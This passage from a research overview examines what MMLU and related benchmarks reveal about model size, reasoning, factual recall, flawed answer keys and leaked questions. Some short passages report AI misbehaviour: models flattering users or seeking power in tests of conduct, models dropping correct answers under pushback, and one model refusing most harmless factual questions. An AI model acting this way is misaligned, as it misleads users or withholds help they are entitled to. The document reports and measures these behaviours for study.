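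The study also reports inconsistent scores for OPT 2.7B and OPT 6.7B. Both scored about 20% in the experiment behind the flat curve, but in another experiment they scored 50.0% and 43.8% on MMLU before parts of the two models were swapped. The higher scores fit a sample of 16 questions (8 and 7 correct), and the questions may have come from other subjects, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

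Newer models have passed the supposed ceiling. On all the questions in the same three subjects, the four Llama models scored 25%, 34%, 37% and 56% with direct answering, and Qwen 32B scored 65%. Marín warns that the results might not carry over to other model families, and they did not carry over to Llama and Qwen, which use the same basic design as OPT and Pythia.

### What a high moral score means

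Hendrycks and colleagues considered the moral subjects crucial for alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values. A system that can't identify what most people consider wrong would have trouble avoiding it. Llama 70B's 88% is therefore somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't measure how well the model behaves.

One objection is that such scores mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen ordinary tests, including MMLU, and checked how well it predicted the models' ranking on tests that developers present as measures of safety. For ETHICS, the collection of moral judgments from which MMLU's stories come, the correlation was 82.2%, about as high as that between the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams that cover nearly the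 same material. ETHICS scores correlated almost as strongly with training compute, at 81.6%.

More capable models had more accurate moral knowledge but tended to do worse on two tests of conduct. In MACHIAVELLI, the model plays text adventure games in which it can seek power or harm others. The sycophancy test measures how often the model repeats the answer the user seems to prefer. Ren and colleagues scored both tests so that higher meant safer, and found correlations with capability of −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI and −66.8% for sycophancy.

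The 26 models ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to raise correlations. Among models of similar ability, the correlation with moral knowledge is probably weaker, and the six versions of Llama-2 70B had very different scores in moral scenarios. Ren and colleagues suggest a distinction between knowledge and tendencies, but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation for each new test. A high correlation doesn't make moral knowledge useless, because a model may need to know common moral standards to follow them, even though knowing them is not enough.

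It is also unclear how well a model that gives a correct verdict understands the situation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares people's moral ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 30 short stories and on slightly reworded versions. Some versions differ by a single letter, such as cutting off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the person put debts before buying food for their children, people's average rating fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. A model that mainly reacts to phrases like "pays off debts" can still do well on stories with obvious verdicts.

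Newer tests assess the reasoning as well as the verdict. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, says 53 philosophy experts put together MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Graders check each answer against criteria written for that dilemma, and the full set has more than 23,000 criteria. According to Scale Labs, models meet over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those about weighing the competing considerations. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) cites MoReBench's finding that scaling laws don't predict moral reasoning ability.

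Huang and colleagues' own experiments also found that models can differ widely in accuracy while their reasoning looks much the same. In one test, the model had to choose the more moral of two actions. GPT-5 got 98.8% right and Llama 3.3 70B got 74.8%. Qwen2.5 72B, which is about as large as the Llama model, got 49.9%, no better than guessing. But when they had a language model label the ethical theory behind each step of the reasoning, across this test and two others, all three models switched between theories, for example from duties to consequences, in 55–58% of steps. Switching isn't necessarily a flaw, since models did worse when the prompt restricted them to one theory.

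*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts 13 models' moral explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from obeying authority out of fear of punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6). All of Qwen3-32B's explanations were at stage 5, and all of the much larger Qwen3-235B's were at stage 6. The study still found no difference in kind between the two models' reasoning when it compared them with human development.

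Models also abandon some correct answers when someone disputes them. Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, had models answer MMLU questions, then had a second copy of the same model argue against each answer, whether or not it was right, and asked the first copy to update its answer. OpenAI's o3 dropped only from 92.2% to 90.3%, while GPT-5 dropped from 92.2% to 86.7% and Llama 3.3 70B from 85.1% to 58.3%. Llama held up well on elementary mathematics questions but was markedly weaker on moral disputes questions. The prompt invites the model to change its mind, so part of the drop may reflect obedience rather than weak reasoning. That is still a concern for anyone who wants to rely on a model's moral judgment, because people will argue with it too.

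## What size adds and what step-by-step reasoning adds

A model can get an exam question right by recalling the answer, such as the year a treaty was signed, or by working it out, such as the number of ways to assign ten professors to twenty courses. Many questions need both, as when a physics problem takes a remembered formula and then some arithmetic. Larger models do better on both kinds of question. A small model can make up much of the difference in mathematics by writing out its steps, but very little of it in subjects that depend on facts.

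### Answers corrected and answers lost

Yang and colleagues tried to separate recall from reasoning by running their 15 models on MMLU twice, first asking for a direct answer and then for a long written analysis followed by a solution. Another language model checked whether the final answer in the second run matched the key. They treat direct accuracy as the measure of knowledge, and the reasoning gain (step-by-step accuracy minus direct accuracy) as the contribution of reasoning.

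The gain is the share of questions that the model got wrong directly and right with reasoning, minus the share that it got right directly and wrong with reasoning. Yang and colleagues call these correction and overthinking. If A is direct accuracy, r_c the proportion of wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and r_o the proportion of right answers that it spoils, then:

gain = r_c × (1 − A) − r_o × A

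Qwen 1.5B answered 53.9% of the questions correctly without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers, which added 13.8 points, but it also turned 32.8% of its correct answers into wrong ones, which subtracted 17.7 points. Overall, accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

The step-by-step prompt does not show the model its direct answer, so "correction" compares two separate attempts. A model that guessed on the second attempt would get 25% of its earlier mistakes right by luck, so part of every correction rate is probably due to luck.

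| Model | Direct accuracy | Corrected (points) | Spoiled (points) | Reasoning gain | r_c | r_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 13.8 | 17.7 | −3.9 | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 11.8 | 7.7 | +4.0 | 36.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 6.9 | 5.4 | +1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3B | 52.4% | 17.1 | 13.6 | +3.5 | 35.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 15.9 | 10.4 | +5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
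| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 7.2 | 5.9 | +1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Phi 14B | 78.1% | 10.2 | 4.2 | +6.0 | 46.7% | 5.4% |

(The table leaves out QwQ 32B because its published figures contradict each other. They give 10.0 points corrected and 10.0 spoiled, but a net gain of 7.9.)

When reasoning step by step, larger models change far fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the share of wrong answers they correct hardly varies with size. Qwen 1.5B wrote about as much per question as Qwen 32B (510 tokens against 523), so brevity doesn't explain the small models' problem. Training also matters, since Phi 14B had nearly the same accuracy as Qwen 32B when answering directly, with less than half the parameters, and gained four times as much from reasoning.

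### Mathematics gains and political science loses

Yang and colleagues group the subjects into 13 domains and average the reasoning gain over all their models. Removing QwQ 32B changes the averages slightly:

| Domain | Average gain, all 15 models | Without QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 | +18.8 |
| Physics | +11.5 | +11.1 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 | +8.3 |
| Computer science | +4.4 | +3.9 |
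| Biology and medicine | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Law | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| History | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Political science | −3.0 | −3.1 |

The ranking of domains by gain is quite stable from model to model. Mathematics was among the three domains with the largest gains for all 15 models, and physics was for 14. Separate tests showed a similar contrast, with gains of 20.9 to 40.2 points in mathematics and changes of −8.5 to +14.3 points in medicine.

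Yang and colleagues explain that mistakes in fact-heavy domains come from missing knowledge, which reasoning can't supply, so writing more only gives the model more chances to go wrong. The drop in accuracy from reasoning in these domains shrinks as models grow. In political science, reasoning lowered accuracy by 12.4 points for Qwen 1.5B and 7.1 points for Qwen 3B, but raised it by half a point for Qwen 32B.

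In mathematics, writing out the steps was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in size. Pooling the mathematics questions for each Qwen model gives:

| Qwen model | Direct accuracy | Step-by-step accuracy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 39.4% | 61.4% | 36% |
| 3B | 49.6% | 75.5% | 51% |
| 7B | 57.1% | 84.3% | 63% |
| 14B | 67.5% | 87.4% | 61% |
| 32B | 76.3% | 90.0% | 58% |

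Qwen 3B with reasoning scored 75.5%, almost the same as Qwen 32B without it. In political science, reasoning lowered Qwen 3B's score from 72% to 64%, while Qwen 32B scored 84% answering directly. Step-by-step reasoning can make a small model much more useful for algebra, but not for foreign policy.

### Does size mainly add knowledge?

Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning. From Qwen 1.5B to 32B, accuracy without step-by-step reasoning rose by 25.6 points. The gain from step-by-step reasoning rose by only 5.4 points, from −3.9 to +1.5, and was highest in the 7B model, at +4.0. Llama's gain also peaked at a medium size, 8B.

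The gains level off partly because larger models have fewer mistakes left to correct. Llama 70B gained only 1.3 points from reasoning, but it had already answered 81.1% of the questions correctly without reasoning. If it had started from Llama 8B's 60.3% and kept its own correction and spoiling rates, the formula would give a gain of 10.8 points, twice what Llama 8B gained. This estimate is rough because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to correct. Still, a model that reasons well can show a small gain. In mathematics, the share of errors that reasoning removed stayed near 60% from Qwen 7B upward, while the gain in points halved.

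Direct accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. A model can do some calculation without writing it down, so a direct mathematics score partly reflects reasoning. The score also depends on how easily the prompt misleads the model. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence suggesting a wrong option to the mathematics questions, the 1.5B model's direct accuracy fell from 39% to 8% and its step-by-step accuracy from 62% to 40%, although its knowledge of mathematics had not changed.

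### Facts a model stores but fails to recall

A direct answer can also understate what a model knows, because the model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article text up to just before the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored.

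To count as known, the fact had to pass a harder test. Without the article text, the model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the same direction as Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But the share of facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall grew with size, peaking at 40% without reasoning.

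Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs only one success to count as stored but four to count as known. The definitions can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 missed about 17% of its stored facts even on questions that followed Wikipedia's direction. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on, so the finding that nearly all facts are stored doesn't extend to obscure facts from other sources.

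*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions needed a chain of deductions, so the written steps probably help the model find the fact, much as a person trying to remember a name thinks of related things.

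These results seem to conflict with the small or negative reasoning gains on MMLU's fact-heavy subjects. One likely reason is that MMLU lists the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognize it. The reverse Wikipedia questions were clearly harder than the others when the model had to produce the answer itself, but no harder in multiple-choice form. The models also differ, since most of those Yang and colleagues tested had no special training in long reasoning.

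### Factual recall and parameter count

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used 1,400 questions to measure how factual recall depends on model size. They ask for facts such as the founding year of a museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't deduce such facts, so it must have stored them. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty using six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it and the next weaker one doesn't. The hardest tier has the questions that no reference model could answer. A model's score is the average of its accuracy in the seven tiers.

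Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 points, or about 4.8 points per doubling. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

The slope of the line depends partly on the test's design. Each tier contributes a seventh of the score, or 14.3 points, and each of the five reference models with known sizes is on average about 6.8 times as large as the next smaller one. If each model mastered one more tier than the next smaller one, scores would rise about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to what Li found. A different set of questions could give a different slope, so the slope is less informative than how closely models from 19 developers follow the same line.

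Li also found that mixture-of-experts models follow the line better by total parameters (R² of 0.67) than by active parameters, those in use for any one token (0.41). This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those idle for a given token. However, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) argue in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range automatically lowers R². In the first version of Li's study, size estimates from active parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.69, compared with 1.49 for total parameters.

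Newer models knew no more of these facts than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a given size, scores rose by 0.58 points a month on MMLU and by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Developers reported the MMLU and GPQA scores and don't all use the same test procedure, so a shift toward step-by-step answering may account for some of the rise. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis of Li's own questions in several ways and found no clear improvement over time.

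Better training methods have therefore let small models catch up with older large ones on exams, but not on obscure facts. This makes MMLU scores a poorer guide to model size than scores on Li's test. Across 30 models, parameter count accounted for 70.5% of the variation in MMLU scores and 88.6% in scores on Li's test.

### Why rare facts need larger models

*Predictable Confabulations*, the study of scholarly references, measured how much size and topic frequency each contribute to recall. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, a straight line against the logarithm of size accounted for 79.4% of the variation in average quality, a score from 0 to 1 that combines whether the references are real with whether they are relevant. Looking at each topic separately, the study fitted a formula with both size and topic frequency:

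quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Size alone accounted for 42.1% of the variation, and topic frequency for another 17.8%. The rest presumably reflects factors such as training data, since models of the same size could differ by up to 0.23 in quality.

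According to this formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works, because 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2. To reach a quality of 0.5, a model would need about 41 billion parameters on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and about 1.1 trillion on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The study estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, though the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are too far beyond the sizes tested to be taken literally.

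Larger models also recalled more specialized, less famous papers. The typical real paper that Llama 3.1 8B named had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Fame is only a rough guide to how often training texts mention a particular fact. Among the most prominent places and institutions in Li's questions, models on average got 73% of the names right but only 47% of the founding or opening years. Among the most obscure, they got 30% of the names and 26% of the years. Many texts mention a famous bridge without giving the year it opened. Models did better than expected on the founding years of academic journals, probably because citations repeat journal names and dates. They did worse than expected on towns, whose founding years often appear only in the history section of an article.

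*Predictable Confabulations* explains why larger models recall rarer facts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap, and retrieving one concept brings interference from others. Repetition in the training text strengthens a concept's signal, and a larger network has less interference. A small model can therefore retrieve common facts, but rare ones require a larger model. The researchers use this explanation to motivate their formula and did not test the mechanism directly.

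A simpler explanation is that small models run out of space to store facts. Earlier experiments suggested that models store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, which would make storage proportional to size. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute this rule. They trained small networks on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", and looked for the smallest network that could memorize all of them. For 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the earlier results mainly to training that was too short and poorly tuned.

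This result can't be applied directly to commercial models, because the networks had a single layer and saw each fact up to 40,000 times, whereas a rare fact may appear only a few times in real training text. The table that represents each entity also grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters grew faster than logarithmically. But the experiment weakens the idea that each parameter holds a fixed amount of knowledge. In earlier experiments that Basareh and colleagues cite, models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Too little repetition may limit what a model knows about rare topics as much as too few parameters.

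### Estimating the size of secret models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so Li estimated them from the line for open models. If a closed model answers as many questions as an open model with a trillion parameters would, its estimated size is also a trillion. But small errors in the score become large errors in the size. A 5-point difference changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(5/15.9), or about 2, and a 10-point difference changes it by a factor of more than 4.

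The first version of the study put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it didn't. Wrong answers lost points in that version, so this raised the scores of small models, which often guess wrong. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. After they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion.

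Li replied that different reasonable choices about scoring and which models to include gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised study, which no longer penalizes wrong answers, estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the calibration models have about a trillion parameters or more, so even this range may be too narrow.

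Refusals are another problem, because the test gives no credit when a model declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Taken at face value, the 21.5-point drop would imply that Sonnet 4 is about 22 times smaller. Li treats the size estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds, which is reasonable, although nobody outside the company can check how many of the refused questions the model could have answered.

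The method also assumes that closed models learned from roughly the same kind of text as open ones. If a company trained a model for longer on rare facts, the method would overestimate its size. The estimates are therefore better for ranking models very roughly than for determining any one model's size.

### Newer reasoning models and search tools

Long reasoning adds little to accuracy on Li's questions about obscure facts. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without it, scores rose by an average of 2.3 points. The effect ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest tier, which fits with Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning mostly helps with facts a model has already stored. OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions, which use more computation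 on each answer, scored only about a point higher than the ordinary versions in three of four cases.

Newer reasoning models reduce the need for size in mathematics and much of science, and they recover some facts that a direct answer would miss. They don't make up for facts that a small model never learned.

Search tools could reduce the need to store facts, because a model can look up a founding year instead of remembering it. *Predictable Confabulations* recommends search for the rarest topics, where making the model larger would be prohibitively expensive. Calderon and colleagues argue that stored knowledge will still matter for speed, fluency and combining information from different places. They and Li tested what models know without outside help, so their results don't measure how much search adds.

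Search will probably also help less when the hard part of a question is applying information. A small model with a search engine may find the same facts as a large one but use them less well.

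## Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and scores near the top

Virology is the subject in which Llama improved least with size, and reasoning did not help much either. Among the largest models that Yang and colleagues tested, switching from direct to step-by-step answering raised Llama's score from 52% to 54%, but lowered Gemma's from 54% to 46% and Qwen's from 55% to 50%. Yet all three models scored above 80% in clinical knowledge, nutrition, medical genetics and professional medicine when they answered directly. It would be strange for a model to know that much medicine and so little about viruses. The main reason for the low scores is the answer key, the list of options that count as correct.

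### Checking the keys by hand

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. For each one, the experts checked whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, and whether exactly one option was correct and matched the key. Where possible, they found the original source online and compared its answer with the key, but they made the final decision themselves. The 5,700 labelled questions are called MMLU-Redux.

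Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are flawed, after weighting subjects by their number of questions. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, while nine subjects, including medical genetics and high school government, had no flawed questions.

Many of the errors look like copying mistakes. The virology questions with wrong answer keys are often easy. Some college chemistry questions that ran over several lines lost their last option because part of the question became option A. One formal logic question marks a formula as correct and the same formula with one fewer pair of brackets as wrong. In professional law, the most common flaw was having more than one defensible answer. The questions also rest on the unstated assumption that US law applies.

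A perfect model would lose points on such questions too. Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key, n the share with no correct option, m the share with several correct options and u the share with unclear wording. The expected score is then roughly

1 − w − ¾n − ½m − ¾u

The model always misses a question with a wrong key. If a question has no correct option, the model has to guess and matches the key one time in four. If a question has two correct options, it matches the key half the time. The formula's last term assumes that the model also has to guess on unclear questions. If it can work out what they mean, that term is zero. The formula therefore gives a range, which for virology is 50% to 1 − 0.33 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 62%.

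| Subject | Wrong key | No correct option | Several correct | Unclear | Perfect model | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 33% | 4% | 4% | 16% | 50–62% | 52% |
| College chemistry | 21% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 76–78% | 57% |
| Logical fallacies | 3% | 4% | 3% | 16% | 81–93% | 86% |
| Professional law | 2% | 0% | 11% | 5% | 89–93% | 68% |
| Global facts | 5% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 90–92% | 60% |
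| High school government | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| All of MMLU | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 95–97% | 81% |

Llama 70B's virology score is about what a perfect model would get, given the flawed questions in the test. On the 43 virology questions without flaws, ten leading models of 2024 scored between 86% and 93%. Flawed questions also explain about half of Llama's shortfall in college chemistry, but very little of it in global facts or professional law, where the model's wrong answers were mostly real mistakes.

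The virology range is less certain than the chemistry range. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.92 for college chemistry but only 0.67 for virology.

Removing the flawed questions also changed the order of the models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 8th to a tie for first among ten models. Its original rank of 16th on Stanford's whole leaderboard isn't comparable, because that leaderboard includes more models. Only one correct answer separated first place, with 40 out of 43, from fifth place, with 39.

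Some of the published scores can't be right. GPT-4 Turbo is listed at 53% on all 100 college chemistry questions, which is 53 right answers, and at 76% on the 75 sound ones, which is 57. It can't have more right answers on those 75 questions than on the full set that includes them. The error rates are therefore much better supported than the new rankings.

### Leaked questions

Contamination has the opposite effect, since a model trained on a question can recall an answer it could not have worked out. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for this in 2020. A model gives unusually high probability to text it has memorized, so if memorization were raising GPT-3's scores, it should have been more accurate in the subjects whose question texts it gave higher probability.

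*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* compared the average log-probability of the questions in each subject, without the answers, with accuracy in that subject. The correlation was −0.43 without worked examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. The paper also notes that most of the questions came from PDFs or websites that put the answers on a separate page.

This is decent evidence that GPT-3 hadn't memorized whole subjects word for word. But a subject's average also depends on how predictable the wording is, and a few leaked questions would hardly change it. The check also covers only exact copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on reworded test questions reached GPT-4's level on MMLU. Searching the training text for overlapping phrases is unreliable too, because different multiple-choice questions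 often have similar options.

*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provided more direct evidence that questions had leaked. When given only the text of MMLU questions, some models produced the original answer options word for word.

Zhao and colleagues then built a replacement with 20,000 four-option questions from more than 1,000 websites. They reworded each question, shuffled its options, and about half the time replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They keep 10,000 questions secret and intended to publish the rest. Before publication, almost every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other, so a growing gap would suggest that the public half had leaked into training data.

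GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret half. Three model families show how the drop varied with size (all with five worked examples):

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop in points | Share of score above chance that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 37.9% | 38.3% | −0.4 | 103% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 52.4% | 47.1% | 5.3 | 81% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 70.5% | 58.1% | 12.4 | 73% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 | 68% |
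| Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | 57.3% | 11.1 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.3% | 43.9% | 7.4 | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3% | 53.7% | 17.6 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | 11.3 | 77% |

Larger models usually lost more points, but they also started with higher scores. As a share of the score above chance, the loss grew steadily with size only for Qwen 2. For Llama 3, the larger model lost a slightly smaller share.

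Much of the drop is unrelated to leaks, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the new questions before any rewriting, so 8.2 of its 14.6 lost points come from the change of questions. Rewording and shuffling, which leave the difficulty about the same, lowered its score by another 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The "None of the other choices" option lowered all three models' scores by about 4.6 points, probably just by making the questions harder. Zhao and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more sensitive to the rewriting, but differences of half a point are weak evidence for that.

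Rewriting the original MMLU questions in the same way lowered GPT-4o's score more than rewriting the new ones had, which fits with MMLU having leaked. Leaks could therefore exaggerate the effect of model size on MMLU scores, but they don't account for all of it. From the smallest to the largest model, Llama 3 gained 13.6 points on MMLU and 11.6 on the secret questions, and Gemma 2 gained 23.9 and 20.0. The difference was much larger for Qwen 2, which gained 44.4 points on MMLU and 25.4 on the secret questions, though harder questions could explain part of it.

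Wrong answer keys can also help detect leaks, because a model that knows the subject should miss those questions unless it has seen the key. A virology score well above 62% would be suspicious. Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on flawed questions than on sound ones, but did about as well or better on the flawed ones in professional law and formal logic. They suggest memorization as a possible reason. This evidence is weak, because only 2 of the 18 flawed law questions and 1 of the 13 flawed formal logic questions had a wrong key. Most of the others had several correct options, and a good model will often choose the one in the key.

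### Prompts

Prompts also shift scores, for some models more than others. In the retest by Mai and Liang, all eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported. The 17 open models scored half a point higher on average, and only Mistral 7B differed from its reported score by more than 2 points. This doesn't prove that the developers of closed models inflated their scores, because the prompts weren't always the same. For example, Mai and Liang had to change the prompt for Claude 2, which only accepted Anthropic's conversation format.

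Still, the differences are large enough to reverse rankings. Claude 2.1 led the open model Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the reported scores but trailed it by 4.3 points in the retest. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro with five examples, while Mai and Liang got 70.0% and another group of researchers got 65.2%.

Comparisons within a model family changed much less in the retest. Llama 3 gained 12.9 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters in Meta's figures and 12.5 in the retest. Llama 2 gained 23.6 points between 7 and 70 billion in Meta's figures and 23.7 in the retest. A developer usually tests all its own models the same way, so most of the bias cancels out.

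Comparing models of different sizes only works if the prompt suits all of them. On the secret half of MMLU-CF, the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 43.9%, 53.7% and 63.9% with five worked examples in the prompt, and 30.5%, 32.1% and 64.2% without any. Accuracy rises steadily with size when the prompt includes examples, but without them an ability seems to appear suddenly between 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller models knew much more than their scores without examples suggest, and probably failed to give their answers in the expected form.

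The wording of the examples matters less when a model already follows instructions well. In 2020, five examples raised GPT-3's score from 37.7% to 43.9%, while they raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-CF by only 1.5 points.

### Why subjects bunch together near the top

By 2026, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Flawed questions limit even a perfect model to about 95–97%, so there is little room for improvement. On Wang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 92.38%, only 2.9 points above the tenth-placed model and 6.3 above the fiftieth. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had scored 74.1%.

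Smaller models have caught up as well. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 84.3% on MMLU-Pro, more than 14 points above Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model with over twice as many parameters. Vals AI no longer runs MMLU-Pro on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy test.

Because the S-curve of accuracy flattens near the top, gaps between subjects shrink there even if the underlying differences in knowledge stay the same. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test follows

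accuracy = 25% + 75% × σ(z)

where z is how well a model knows the subject and σ is the logistic function. Let one subject always be 1 unit of z behind another. When the stronger subject is at z = 1, the scores are 79.8% and 62.5%, a gap of 17 points. At z = 4, they are 98.7% and 96.4%, a gap of 2, although the weaker subject is as far behind on z as before.

Wrong answer keys can then reopen the gap between subjects. If a tenth of the weaker subject's keys were wrong, its score would stop at around 90% while the other subject's score continued toward 100%. So for the very best models, the ranking of subjects by score may mostly reflect how accurate their answer keys are.

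Stricter scoring can reveal some of the differences between models with scores near the top. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with images. The top five got 96–98% right in single attempts, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

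### Humanity's Last Exam

Harder questions are the other way to separate strong models. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Experts wrote the questions, and the organizers kept only those that leading models failed. Most are short-answer rather than multiple-choice, so guessing helps very little.

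OpenAI's o1 had the top score when the exam launched, 8.3%. By February 12, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Starting scores were low partly because the exam included only questions that the models of the time got wrong. Low scores at launch in both chemistry and history would therefore not show that models were equally weak in the two subjects.

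The total also hides differences between subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and the humanities and social sciences together 9%. A model that gets 48% in every subject has about the same total as one that gets 80% in mathematics and 26% in everything else. A big rise in the total may therefore come mainly from mathematics, where models have improved greatly.

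Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to raise the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and models miss all of these but answer 80% of the others correctly. Of every 100 questions, the filter keeps the 5 with wrong keys and 19 of the others, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Expert reviewers then have to catch the errors, and they seem to have missed quite a few. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, and the exam's own team partly replicated the finding.

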